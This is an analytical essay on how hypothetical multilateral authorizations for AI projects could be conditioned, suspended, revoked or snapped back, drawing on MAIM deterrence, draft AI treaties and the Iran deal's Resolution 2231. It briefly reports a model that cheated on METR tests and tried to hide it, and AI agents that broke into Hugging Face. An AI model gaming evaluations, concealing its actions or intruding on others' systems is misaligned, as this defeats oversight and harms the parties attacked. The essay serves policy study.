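# Revocation, conditionality and snapback clauses in AI project authorizations

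## AI authorizations and the threats they suspend

An AI project authorization is a decision by several states to let a named AI project go ahead under stated conditions, and in return to suspend the threats they would otherwise hold against it. These threats might be sanctions, cyberattacks on the project's computers or, in the most extreme case, air strikes. Conditionality makes the permission depend on the project's conduct, while revocation and snapback clauses set out how the permission ends and how the threats return. No state has granted such an authorization, and no treaty provides for one. The question of how one should end arises because some people who propose using threats to control advanced AI also expect that some project will eventually go ahead with its rivals' consent.

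### The deterrence argument

The best-known proposal built on threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. MAIM is a deterrence regime in which states hold back from dangerous AI projects because rivals threaten to sabotage, sanction or attack them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

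Their main worry is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development entirely by themselves. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 copies of a system that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human pace. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. If the developer keeps control of the result, the state behind it may acquire weapons that defeat everyone else's nuclear deterrent, leaving rival states at its mercy. If the developer loses control, rival states are in danger along with everybody else. A rival government therefore has a reason to stop the project before it finishes, regardless of how hard it thinks advanced AI is to control.

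The means of sabotaging a rival's AI project are fairly cheap. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and moves to covert sabotage, for instance degrading the training process so that the finished model performs poorly. The next steps are open cyberattacks on a datacenter or its power plant, then physical attacks, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Defence is expensive by comparison. Burying a large datacenter would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

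In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain that states would disrupt an AI project whenever they perceived it as an imminent threat, rather than retaliating after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. Disruption therefore depends largely on how other states perceive a project, and a state cannot prevent it by announcing that its intentions are peaceful. They remark that American assurances of peaceful intent would not reassure Russia.

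### Why a tolerated project needs an exemption

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, concludes by looking ahead to a period of détente in which a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion" could produce a superintelligence, with little tolerance for risk and a negotiated sharing of the benefits. Elsewhere, the paper singles out intelligence recursion as the activity to deter. Only supervision and the consent of rivals make it acceptable, and someone must record that consent in a form that defence ministries will respect. The paper leaves the terms open.

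The acceptable project and the alarming one may look similar from the outside. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, made this point in *Refining MAIM* (2025), soon after the proposal appeared. The paper lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line: nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the line, the deterring state can monitor it, and that state can explain it clearly to the other side. MAIM does badly on all three. A model trained to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Even developers cannot predict how good a new model will be, and its abilities can grow after training as people fine-tune it or build tools around it. A foreign government has to judge all this through spies. A state can also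 move toward the line in steps too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence has never needed exact lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could meet a nuclear response. Outsiders don't know how destructive it would have to be, and no rival seems willing to find out. This is a fair answer when the aim is to deter a reckless project, but it is much less useful to a government that wants to comply. That government needs to know what would provoke an attack on its datacenter, and it can hardly plan several years of work around a guess about what a rival will tolerate. An authorization sets an exact line for a single project.

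An authorization might also help with inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections of one another. MIRI finds this circular, because a state is supposed to make the threat after a rival crosses a red line, but it cannot monitor that line until it has the inspections. Under an authorization, a state admits inspectors in exchange for safety from sabotage.

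Offering a state an exemption from sabotage in return for accepting inspectors is worth only as much as the threat it removes, and MIRI doubts that the threat is worth much. A developer whose training run is sabotaged can go back to an earlier saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, the players for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and development slowed but never stopped, though MIRI concedes that the sample is small. If real sabotage would have the same effect, a state gains little from the exemption except some speed, and it may prefer to do without the inspectors. The offer is more attractive if it also suspends threats other than tampering with code. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that powerful states could block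 the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years.

### One invented authorization

Suppose State A wants to train a larger model than its rivals, States B and C, would normally tolerate. The three agree on a five-year authorization. A accepts a cap on its training compute, confines the work to declared sites, and lets inspectors from B and C live there. B and C pledge not to sabotage the project and lift their sanctions on A's chip imports.

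In the second year, the inspectors find an undeclared network connection at one site. The parties halt training there until A explains the connection and an inspector checks the explanation. This is a *suspension*, a temporary stop to all or part of what was authorized, with stated conditions for resuming. The authorization and the pledge both remain in force, so B may not attack the site while it is idle.

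A *revocation* ends the authorization because of conduct or changed facts. If the inspectors found a whole datacenter that A had hidden, B and C might decide to revoke the authorization, or it might end automatically under the text. The authorization could also be revoked when A has done nothing wrong, for example if the model turned out to have an ability to design weapons that nobody foresaw when the parties set the cap.

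If nothing goes wrong and the five years run out, the authorization *lapses*, with no finding of fault. The practical result for A may be the same as revocation, since B's pledge ends too. The provision that sets the end date is a *sunset clause*. Sunset clauses can also apply to other terms, such as the restrictions on A or the right of B and C to enforce them. If the right to complain expired after four years, nobody could remove A's protection during the fifth.

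A *snapback* is a way to revoke an authorization by restoring penalties. If B files a complaint, the sanctions and the threat of sabotage return after a fixed period unless some body votes to keep them lifted. If that body deadlocks, A therefore loses its exemption, which it would keep under an ordinary voting rule.

The promise of restraint is probably the harder half of the bargain to verify. In the example, resident inspectors watch A, but nobody is watching B and C. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that training runs are hard to predict even when no one interferes, which can hide many kinds of attack. If A's run goes badly in the third year, A may suspect that B has broken its pledge but be unable to show it.

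### The nearest proposal

The closest written proposal to this is a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its main measure is a limit on training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs. The draft bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP need approval, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025,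 must be housed in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, at first just the two leading powers, decides by consensus, and a Coalition Technical Body does the daily work. Other articles restrict research, protect whistleblowers, provide for withdrawal and, as a last resort, permit force.

The agreement consists mostly of prohibitions, but it also contains some permissions. A training run in the middle band needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Either side may refuse, and the technical body can later order a pause if the model behaves worryingly. It may also let particular activities, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, exceed the banned level under its oversight. Under the definitions, if a developer exceeds the training limits without explicit authorization from the technical body, the parties are to assume that it aims at superintelligence,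 so the same amount of computation can be lawful or an emergency depending on whether the developer has permission.

The larger permission comes at the end of the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for lifting the restrictions may include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), a consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and the creation of a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution. That project would need an authorization in the full sense. Scher and colleagues leave the details open to debate, and none of the fifteen articles, as described in MIRI's *Summary*, sets out how the project would run or how it might lose its permission.

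None of this is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist. The path that MIRI sketches in its summary starts far short of this, with a joint American and Chinese commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Advance notice of major training runs comes only at the next stage.

### The Iran precedent and the dilemma

The Iran nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), is the best case for studying how such a bargain works once it is in force. Iran concluded it on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union's foreign policy chief. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, verified by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in exchange for relief from nuclear-related sanctions. Six days later, the UN Security Council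 unanimously endorsed the deal in *Resolution 2231* (2015), with a snapback rule under which UN sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. The deal took practical effect on 16 January 2016, but more than two years later the United Nations (2018) still had 23 individuals and 61 entities on its sanctions list. In May 2018 President Donald Trump withdrew the United States, the most powerful party, and began to restore American sanctions without going through the agreed complaint procedure. The other parties still recognized the permission that the deal gave Iran.

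State A would have that history in mind when it negotiated. Suppose B and C can end the authorization only by a unanimous vote, and one of the voters is A's ally. A could then build its hidden datacenter and face no consequences even if inspectors reported it. A would be safer than with no authorization at all, because B would have to break its word to act. Now suppose B can end the authorization with a letter. A has shown foreign inspectors where its machines are, which also gives them a list of targets, but the protection it gets in return may last only until B's next change of government. If A is prudent, it would refuse those terms, or sign them and keep something hidden.

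## Conduct that should end an authorization

State A would have less to fear from B's letter if B could send it only after certain events. The authorization could describe those events in general terms, which somebody would have to interpret, or it could list specific acts. International law offers an example of general wording, and American nuclear export law lists specific acts.

### Material breach

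The default rule comes from the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that governs how states make and end treaties. Article 60 lets states respond to a *material breach*, which is either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or a violation of a term essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The definition does not mention the size of the violation. If A's authorization exists to keep training under a cap, a run 1% over the cap violates an essential term, and so does a run ten times over it. Some lawyers also require the violation to be significant, but parties can then dispute what counts as significant. When governments discussed the draft article at the UN in 1967, Ceylon objected that states would often find it hard to determine whether a breach was material, according to a compilation by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization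 (AALCO).

Treaty law's remedies for breach are slow. After a material breach of a treaty with several parties, the others can terminate it only by unanimous agreement, though a state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. The state must first give written notice with reasons and then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. Three months might cover much of a large training run. However, a treaty's own provisions on breach take precedence over Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, so these rules would govern an AI authorization only where its drafters had left a gap.

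The UN Security Council used a different phrase in its resolution on Iran, which requires the complaint that starts the snapback to concern "significant non-performance" of commitments under the nuclear deal. The resolution does not define the phrase, so it is unclear which of the many limits Iran accepted matter most or how large a shortfall is significant. The threshold for inspectors to report a problem is lower. According to the United Nations, the head of the IAEA must report whenever he has reasonable grounds to believe there is an issue of concern directly affecting the fulfilment of commitments. An AI authorization could usefully separate the two thresholds in the same way, so that inspectors report suspicions early without having to decide whether those suspicions are serious enough to end the permission.

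A needs to know what conduct would end its permission, because it is about to spend several years and a great deal of money on the project. It can learn very little about that from a phrase like "significant non-performance". There is still a case for vague wording, because the parties to an AI authorization cannot foresee everything a developer might do, and a closed list of forbidden acts would encourage A to look for a harmful act that is not on it.

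### The American list

Section 129 of the Atomic Energy Act, printed in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, stops American nuclear exports after specified conduct. It applies to any state without nuclear weapons that the president finds to have done one of the following since March 1978:

- exploded a nuclear device
- ended or repudiated IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of inspection and accounting
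- materially violated a safeguards agreement
- worked with nuclear material in ways directly significant for making a bomb, without sufficient progress toward stopping

Further entries apply to all countries, even nuclear powers. They include materially violating a cooperation agreement with the United States and helping another state work toward a nuclear weapon.

Applying the cutoff takes judgment. A nuclear explosion is a plain fact, but the word "materially" brings back the problem that Ceylon raised. The entry on bomb-related work lets the president judge whether the state is making enough progress towards ending that work, which at least gives an offender a chance to stop before it loses its supplies. The president can also waive the cutoff by determining that it would seriously prejudice American non-proliferation aims or otherwise jeopardize the common defence. Congress then has 60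 days to object. Until 2008 it could block the waiver by a concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature, but it now has to enact a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

An AI authorization may need a waiver for the same reason, since revoking it could do more harm than the breach. The American waiver works because one government both supplies the goods and decides whether to stop supplying them. In an authorization among several states, if state B waived a breach by state A, state C would still feel threatened, so the text would have to specify whether one state's waiver binds the others.

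Section 123 of the same act also requires most cooperation agreements with states that lack nuclear weapons to let the United States demand its material and equipment back if the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Fewer events trigger this right than trigger the export cutoff. The right also covers special nuclear material, such as plutonium, that the partner produced with American supplies. Separately, the partner must guarantee that safeguards on those supplies will continue for as long as it controls them, even if the cooperation agreement ends.

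The right of return would work well for AI chips, which inspectors can count and remove, but badly for a trained model, because A could hand over one copy and keep another. The continuing safeguards are probably the more useful precedent. A might agree to inspections of any model trained under the authorization for as long as the model exists, whatever happens to the rest of the agreement.

### Exceeding a quantity

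An AI authorization might list four kinds of trigger: exceeding a set quantity, hiding or obstructing, producing a dangerous result without fault, and misuse. Quantities are the easiest to write down, and the obvious one is training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a datacenter could account for it. The operator keeps a record of its chips' work, and a verifier reruns part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. The operator then shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

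Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult, because computers that rival governments both trust would be hard to set up and a state could spread one training run over many modest datacenters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three rely on hardware, namely security features in the chips, taps on the network between them and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues think a state could probably still evade the hardware methods today, and that the other three need little preparation but may or may not work. In the meantime, physical access can often substitute for missing technology, which is a good reason for A to accept resident inspectors.

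Very small clusters are a lesser worry because they would take so long to reach the banned level of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is closely related to the MIRI draft agreement and rates an H100 chip at 990 trillion operations a second. At full speed, sixteen H100s, the most that either draft allows outside monitored facilities, would need about two years to reach that level, while a thousand would need about 12 days.

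Even a perfectly measured overrun is weak evidence of danger. Scher and colleagues point out that better algorithms and data rapidly raise what a developer can achieve with a given amount of compute, so any fixed cap will become a worse proxy for risk over time. An overrun can also be an honest mistake. Under the treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It site, a state that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and may resume only if the international agency approves. Such a suspension seems right for an overrun that A reports itself. Revocation would fit a large or repeated overrun that A tried to disguise. The margin should be wider than the error in the accounting, or A could lose its permission because of a faulty power meter.

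### Hiding and obstructing

A refusal to admit inspectors is the easiest breach to verify, because the inspectors witness it themselves. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define refusal as a violation in itself, and that in nuclear non-proliferation states may presume that a government which refuses to cooperate is hiding a substantive breach. Undeclared sites are much harder to find. Scher and Thiergart would rather track AI chips from the factory onward than search for secret datacenters, since only a few companies can make the chips. Once somebody finds a hidden datacenter, B and C need not work out what its computers were doing, because A has already broken its promise to declare its sites.

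Concealment on that scale justifies revocation more clearly than any other trigger. The other parties gave up their threats because they could see the project, and by hiding it A has removed their reason for the bargain. A smaller lapse, such as a missing log file or the undeclared network connection in A's second year, justifies only suspension.

Obstruction needs more care, because a government can obstruct inspectors without having what they are looking for. The Security Council declared Iraq in material breach of its disarmament obligations in 1991 and again in 2002, each time partly because it had failed to cooperate with inspectors. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons. A state may also refuse entry to protect military secrets unrelated to AI. A sensible clause would suspend the project as soon as the state refuses entry, offer inspectors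 whom both sides accept, and allow revocation if the state still refuses after a short fixed period.

### Dangerous results without fault

Suppose A keeps every promise and its model turns out to be able to design a biological weapon. A has committed no breach, so Article 60 does not help B. The closest general doctrine is fundamental change of circumstances, in Article 62 of the *Vienna Convention*, but it applies only to changes the parties did not foresee. Governments that had spent months negotiating over dangerous AI capabilities would struggle to claim they had not foreseen this one. If they want the power to stop A in this situation, they have to write it into the authorization.

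They would then need a way to measure the capability. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new model from OpenAI (METR, 2026). A time horizon is the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software setup. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* that the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done.

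The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts. The trade publication R&D World gives three estimates. METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, which put the time horizon at about 11.3 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes put it above 270 hours, far beyond the range in which the test is reliable. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these numbers a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that excluding the cheating attempts also removed data from some of the most informative tasks.

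If an authorization ended at a time horizon of 40 hours, A would keep its permission under the first rule and lose it under the other two. The parties should choose a scoring rule in advance, but the result could still be uncertain, because 40 hours lies well inside the interval around the 71-hour estimate. The standard rule is also awkward as a treaty term because it counts cheating as failure. A model that cheats more gets a lower score, so A's permission would be safer with a less trustworthy model. The rule makes sense for METR, which has no reason to credit a model with work it did not do, but B wants to know what the model could do if it tried.

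The developer may also control the evidence. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) classed the model as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. Such a yes-or-no category is simpler to write into a treaty than a number of hours. But OpenAI assigned the categories to its own product, and rival governments would not accept A's assessment of its own model.

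Scher and Thiergart judge the science of evaluations to be at an early stage, so a capability trigger should first lead to suspension. An inconclusive test should also be a reason to suspend, because otherwise A would benefit from having a model that nobody can measure. Revocation would follow if further tests confirmed the dangerous ability and A would neither remove it nor contain the model.

### Accidents and late reports

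Losing control of an AI system is also dangerous and may involve no bad intent. It leaves evidence that a capability score does not provide. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and coverage in Fortune, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI and two outside organizations published reports on 26 August.

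Scher and colleagues would require a state to acknowledge another party's concern within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If A's project had been in OpenAI's place and B had raised the matter on 16 July, A's answer would have been due on 21 July, one day after the attribution. B could have raised it that early only by guessing whom to ask, since the attribution had not yet been made.

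A duty to report an accident without being asked needs a starting point. If the clock starts when the accident happens, A may be in breach before it knows about it. If it starts when A attributes the accident to its own system, A has a reason to investigate slowly. The dates in another incident involving OpenAI's agents, at the online portal of Australia's Medicare health insurance scheme, run from June to September 2026. A span of several months could mean that a developer failed to notice, that it noticed but could not identify the cause, or that it knew and kept quiet. The fairest starting point is probably when A knew, or would have known if it had read its own logs. Inspectors would need access to those logs to establish when that was.

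Reporting an accident late should usually count as a more serious breach than the accident itself. Even a careful developer can have an accident, but withholding a report is a decision that leaves the other parties exposed to a danger they don't know about. If the accident alone ended the authorization, the developer would also have a strong reason to hide it. Some accidents may still make the project intolerable however promptly the developer reports them, such as a system copying itself onto computers outside anyone's control. The penalty for late reporting should grow with the delay, because if one missed deadline led straight to revocation, a developer that was already a day late would have nothing to gain by coming forward.

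### Misuse

Misuse covers military or coercive use of the model and letting its weights leak. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run it. A government that threatens its neighbours with an authorized system has destroyed the basis of the authorization, so revocation is the natural response. But misuse can be hard to prove. Threats may be public, but the victim of a cyberattack may struggle to show which model wrote the code, and military use would take place on networks that inspectors cannot enter. Scher and Thiergart consider it difficult to monitor every running copy of a model. They suggest security strong enough to keep the weights inside one datacenter, and monitoring that datacenter closely.

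If the weights appear on the internet, anyone can confirm the leak by comparing the files, but theft by an intelligence service may never be discovered. Suspending or revoking the authorization would not retrieve the copies, so the response has to depend on A's part in the leak. Deliberately passing the weights to an ally would justify revocation, while a theft would justify suspension until A has repaired its security.

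The thief might be B. Article 62 of the *Vienna Convention* prevents a state from relying on a change of circumstances that its own breach caused, and an authorization should contain a similar rule. Otherwise B could steal A's model and then cite the theft as grounds for restoring its threats.

### How often an alarm is right

Almost all of these triggers rely on detection methods that make mistakes. When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the method is fairly good. Suppose 5% of 1,000 checks involve a violation, and the method catches 90% of violations but also raises an alarm in 10% of the innocent cases. It would then raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

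| | Violation | No violation | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 50 | 950 | |
| One alarm | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| Two independent alarms | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |

If B revoked the authorization after a single alarm, it would be wrong about two times in three. If B waited for a second, independent alarm, it would be right 81% of the time. But it would then catch 81% of violations instead of 90%, and miss 9.5 instead of 5.

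This result depends heavily on the two methods being independent. Two agencies reading the same power meter effectively have a single alarm. If the second method has a 50% chance of repeating each false alarm from the first, perhaps because an unusual but lawful workload confuses both, the share of double alarms that are correct falls to about 46%. It is better to combine methods that fail for different reasons, such as a network tap and a whistleblower.

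### Inspection before revocation

An inspection is the most valuable second check because it can settle the question directly. Scher and colleagues provide for *challenge inspections*, which a state can request at a suspected site on the basis of credible information. Once the Executive Council calls for one, the host must grant access within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. If the Council finds a violation, its options are extra monitoring, surrender of hardware, sanctions, and recommending direct action against the project.

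However, a delay gives a cheater time. If B asks for clarification first, the five days for a reply and the 24 hours for access add up to six days, not counting the Council's deliberations. In six days, 10,000 hidden H100s running at half their rated speed would perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, more than twice the banned level. A could not easily move the chips under surveillance, but it could erase records or send the trained weights elsewhere over a network.

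The strength of this objection depends on how bad each mistake would be. With the numbers above, among cases with a single alarm, 95 are innocent for every 45 that are guilty. Revoking at once therefore makes sense if overlooking a violation is more than about 2.1 times as bad as revoking wrongly. People who expect an unchecked project to kill everyone will think the ratio is far higher, and on their premises they are right to distrust a rule that makes B wait for certainty.

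But instead of revoking or waiting, B can require A to stop training at all declared sites while the inspectors work. This stops any cheating at those sites, and if A is innocent, it loses some days of training. A hidden site is harder to deal with because it would keep running through a suspension, so when B suspects one, it should be able to skip the request for clarification and ask for an inspection immediately. Revocation would not shut down a hidden site either. It would free B to attack the site, but B would first have to know where it was.

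A duty to inspect before revoking an authorization only works if the inspection is certain to happen, because a suspect that can veto the inspection can also prevent the revocation. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council must approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The treaty draft on the If Anyone Builds It site requires only a majority.

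A also needs protection, because B is its rival and gains from every stoppage. Both drafts limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country, unless the Council changes the limit. At the error rates above, B would get an alarm in 14% of its checks. If it requested an inspection after each one, it would use up all 20 after about 143 checks, so it would have to save them for its most serious suspicions.

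B can also lose legal rights by waiting. Under Article 45 of the *Vienna Convention*, a state that knows about a breach and carries on as though the treaty were still in force may lose the right to invoke that breach later. B might then feel pressure to revoke early to preserve that right. The authorization can remove this pressure by stating that B does not waive its right to revoke by asking for an explanation, sending inspectors or accepting a suspension.

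## How a snapback clause reverses the default

Suppose the inspectors have finished their work, and B thinks A's conduct should end the authorization while C disagrees. A snapback clause sets a *reversed default*, meaning that the penalties return if B and C never agree, so A keeps its permission only if enough states vote to preserve it. The UN Security Council put a rule of this kind into paragraphs 10 to 15 of Resolution 2231.

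### From complaint to sanctions

Paragraph 10 lists all the parties to the Iran nuclear deal, including the United States and the European Union, as "JCPOA participants" and encourages them to settle disputes through the deal's own procedure. Under paragraph 11, any "JCPOA participant State" may notify the Council of an issue it believes constitutes significant non-performance. The word "State" excludes the European Union. The complainant does not need a finding from the IAEA's inspectors or the support of a second government.

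Within 30 days of the notification, the Council must vote on a draft resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. If no member submits a draft within 10 days, the Council's president must do so. This duty protects Iran, because the relief would end automatically if nobody called a vote.

Under paragraph 12, if the Council has not adopted the draft by midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, six earlier resolutions from 2006 to 2010 apply again as they did before the deal, and nobody has to negotiate new sanctions. Parts of Resolution 2231 end at the same time, including the channel through which states could get approval to sell Iran nuclear-related goods and the provision that would have ended the Council's consideration of the issue after ten years. The old sanctions therefore return without an end date. Lifting them again would take a new resolution, which any permanent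 member could veto.

Paragraph 13 lets the complainant stop the sanctions from returning by telling the Council that the issue has been resolved. It also records Iran's statement that it would treat the return of the sanctions, even in part, as grounds to stop performing its own commitments. The Council only "notes" this statement without endorsing it, but every government that voted for the resolution knew about it.

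Paragraphs 14 and 15 cover companies that did business with Iran during the sanctions relief. The returning sanctions do not apply retroactively to contracts signed earlier, as long as the work is consistent with the nuclear deal, Resolution 2231 and the six earlier resolutions. The last condition removes much of the protection, since a contract to deliver goods those resolutions banned would apparently fail it. The Council adds that it does not intend to harm firms whose business was lawful at the time, and encourages states to consult on reducing such harm. A company selling chips to A would want clearer terms, for example on whether it could deliver the rest of an order that A had already paid for.

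### The slower procedure in the deal

The nuclear deal has its own dispute procedure, in its paragraphs 36 and 37, which a complainant is supposed to use before going to the Council. Affaki (2020), in *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back*, divides the whole process into five steps:

1. A participant complains to the Joint Commission, a standing body of all the participants, which has 15 days to resolve the issue.
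2. If that fails, the foreign ministers have another 15 days. Alongside the ministers or instead of them, an Advisory Board of three people may give a non-binding opinion, also within 15 days. Each side in the dispute appoints one member, and the third is independent.
3. The Joint Commission has up to five days to consider the opinion.
4. A complainant who is still unsatisfied may stop performing its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or do both.
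5. The Council's 30 days begin.

The procedure takes 65 days if everyone uses all the time available. The Joint Commission and the ministers can extend their own deadlines, but only by consensus, so Iran could not delay a complainant that refused an extension. A complainant could also choose to wait much longer. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the procedure against Iran in January 2020 and did not notify the Council until August 2025.

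Affaki's main criticism is that none of the decision-makers is neutral. The participants, including the complainant, sit on the Joint Commission, and the one independent person in the process can only help write a nonbinding opinion. One effect is a disagreement about whether Iran ever used the procedure. Affaki writes that Iran announced from May 2019 onward that it would stop meeting its commitments, without going through the required steps. Two former American ambassadors, Pickering and Luers (2020), write in *What You Should Know about "Snapback"* that Iran had pursued the procedure against the United States in the summer of 2017 and could claim that the issue remained unresolved. There would be less to dispute if an independent body had kept the record and ruled on it.

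### The vote of 19 September 2025

After the European complaint, the Council voted on 19 September 2025 on whether to continue Iran's sanctions relief. Four members, including Russia and China, voted in favour, nine voted against, and two abstained. A Council resolution needs at least nine votes in favour and no veto from a permanent member, so the draft failed and the sanctions returned.

Under ordinary rules, the same division of opinion would have had the opposite result. The nine opponents of relief would have had to propose a resolution restoring the sanctions. They had just enough votes to pass it, but Russia or China could have vetoed it. The table compares the two rules for this vote and three hypothetical votes, assuming each member votes according to its preference. The ten elected members have no veto.

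| Members' preferences | Ordinary rule: draft to restore sanctions | Reversed default: draft to continue relief |
|---|---|---|
| 4 for relief, including Russia and China; 9 for sanctions; 2 abstain | Vetoed, so relief stays | Only 4 votes, so sanctions return |
| 14 for relief; 1 permanent member for sanctions | Only 1 vote, so relief stays | Vetoed, so sanctions return |
| 14 for relief; 1 elected member for sanctions | Only 1 vote, so relief stays | 14 votes, so relief stays |
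| 8 for relief; 7 abstain | No votes, so relief stays | Only 8 votes, so sanctions return |

Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025), an interview with Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, explains that the complainant could veto the continuation of sanctions relief if Iran had not met its concerns. People often describe snapback as a way to use a Western veto to get around the Russian and Chinese one, but no veto was needed, because the draft to continue relief fell five votes short of the nine required. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, but their votes did not count as vetoes because a draft without nine votes in favour fails anyway.

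The reversed default also changes the effect of abstaining. In August 2020 the United States proposed a resolution to extend the UN arms embargo on Iran, which was due to end that October. According to Opinio Juris' *Pompeo's Attempt to "Snapback" UN Security Council Sanctions on Iran* (2020), two members voted for it, two voted against and eleven abstained. An extension needed nine votes, so the abstentions helped Iran. If the vote had been on continuing sanctions relief, as it is under a snapback clause, the same abstentions would have brought the sanctions back. A government therefore cannot stay out of a dispute between great powers by abstaining, because the drafters of the clause have already decided which side an abstention helps.

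Any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could reimpose the sanctions unilaterally, but Germany could not, as the third row of the table shows. Germany could file a complaint, but it has no veto, so the sanctions would return only if a permanent member voted against relief or at least seven of the fifteen members declined to support it. The common claim that any participant could reimpose the sanctions unilaterally, made by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is therefore too broad.

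### Why states accept such a clause

Galbraith's *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, explains why Russia and China agreed to give up their veto over sanctions on Iran. It starts from the fact that any permanent member can block the repeal of a resolution as well as its passage, a power the legal scholar David Caron called the "reverse veto". After the first Gulf War, for example, the United States could prevent any easing of the Council's sanctions on Iraq for as long as it liked. A government that is unsure about a resolution may therefore prefer to vote no, because it may never be able to undo it.

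The governments most worried about Iranian cheating faced this problem over sanctions relief. If they lifted the sanctions and Iran broke the deal, they would need Russian and Chinese consent to restore them. Snapback removed that risk. Galbraith calls such a clause a "trigger termination", meaning that someone other than the Council can end all or part of a resolution. The clause makes permission easier to grant, because a single supporter can no longer make it permanent. States that badly want the resolution will accept the clause to get it. The clause also helped to build support for the deal in the United States, where President Barack Obama told the public that the country could trigger snapback on its own.

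The snapback let Iran's opponents restore the old sanctions without Russia's agreement, but Iran wanted protection against obstruction too. Weller (2020), in *The Controversy about the Iranian Nuclear Sanctions Snapback*, explains that the limited sanctions remaining under Resolution 2231 were to expire automatically on fixed dates so that no state, and in particular the United States, could keep them in place.

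A state that can end a resolution also gains influence over how others carry it out, because they have reason to take its concerns seriously. Galbraith nevertheless expected states to use this power rarely. A state that ends a popular agreement alone suffers politically, and the other side may rush to finish what it is doing before the termination takes effect. A complainant may also get more from threatening to end the agreement than from ending it. Her prediction seems to have been about right, since states invoked the Iran clause twice in ten years, and one of those attempts failed.

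### The American attempt of 2020

*Standing* is a particular party's right to invoke a clause. The United States tried and failed to invoke snapback in 2020, in a dispute over whether a state could still do so more than two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal. On 20 August, six days after the UN Security Council rejected an American draft resolution on the arms embargo, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran.

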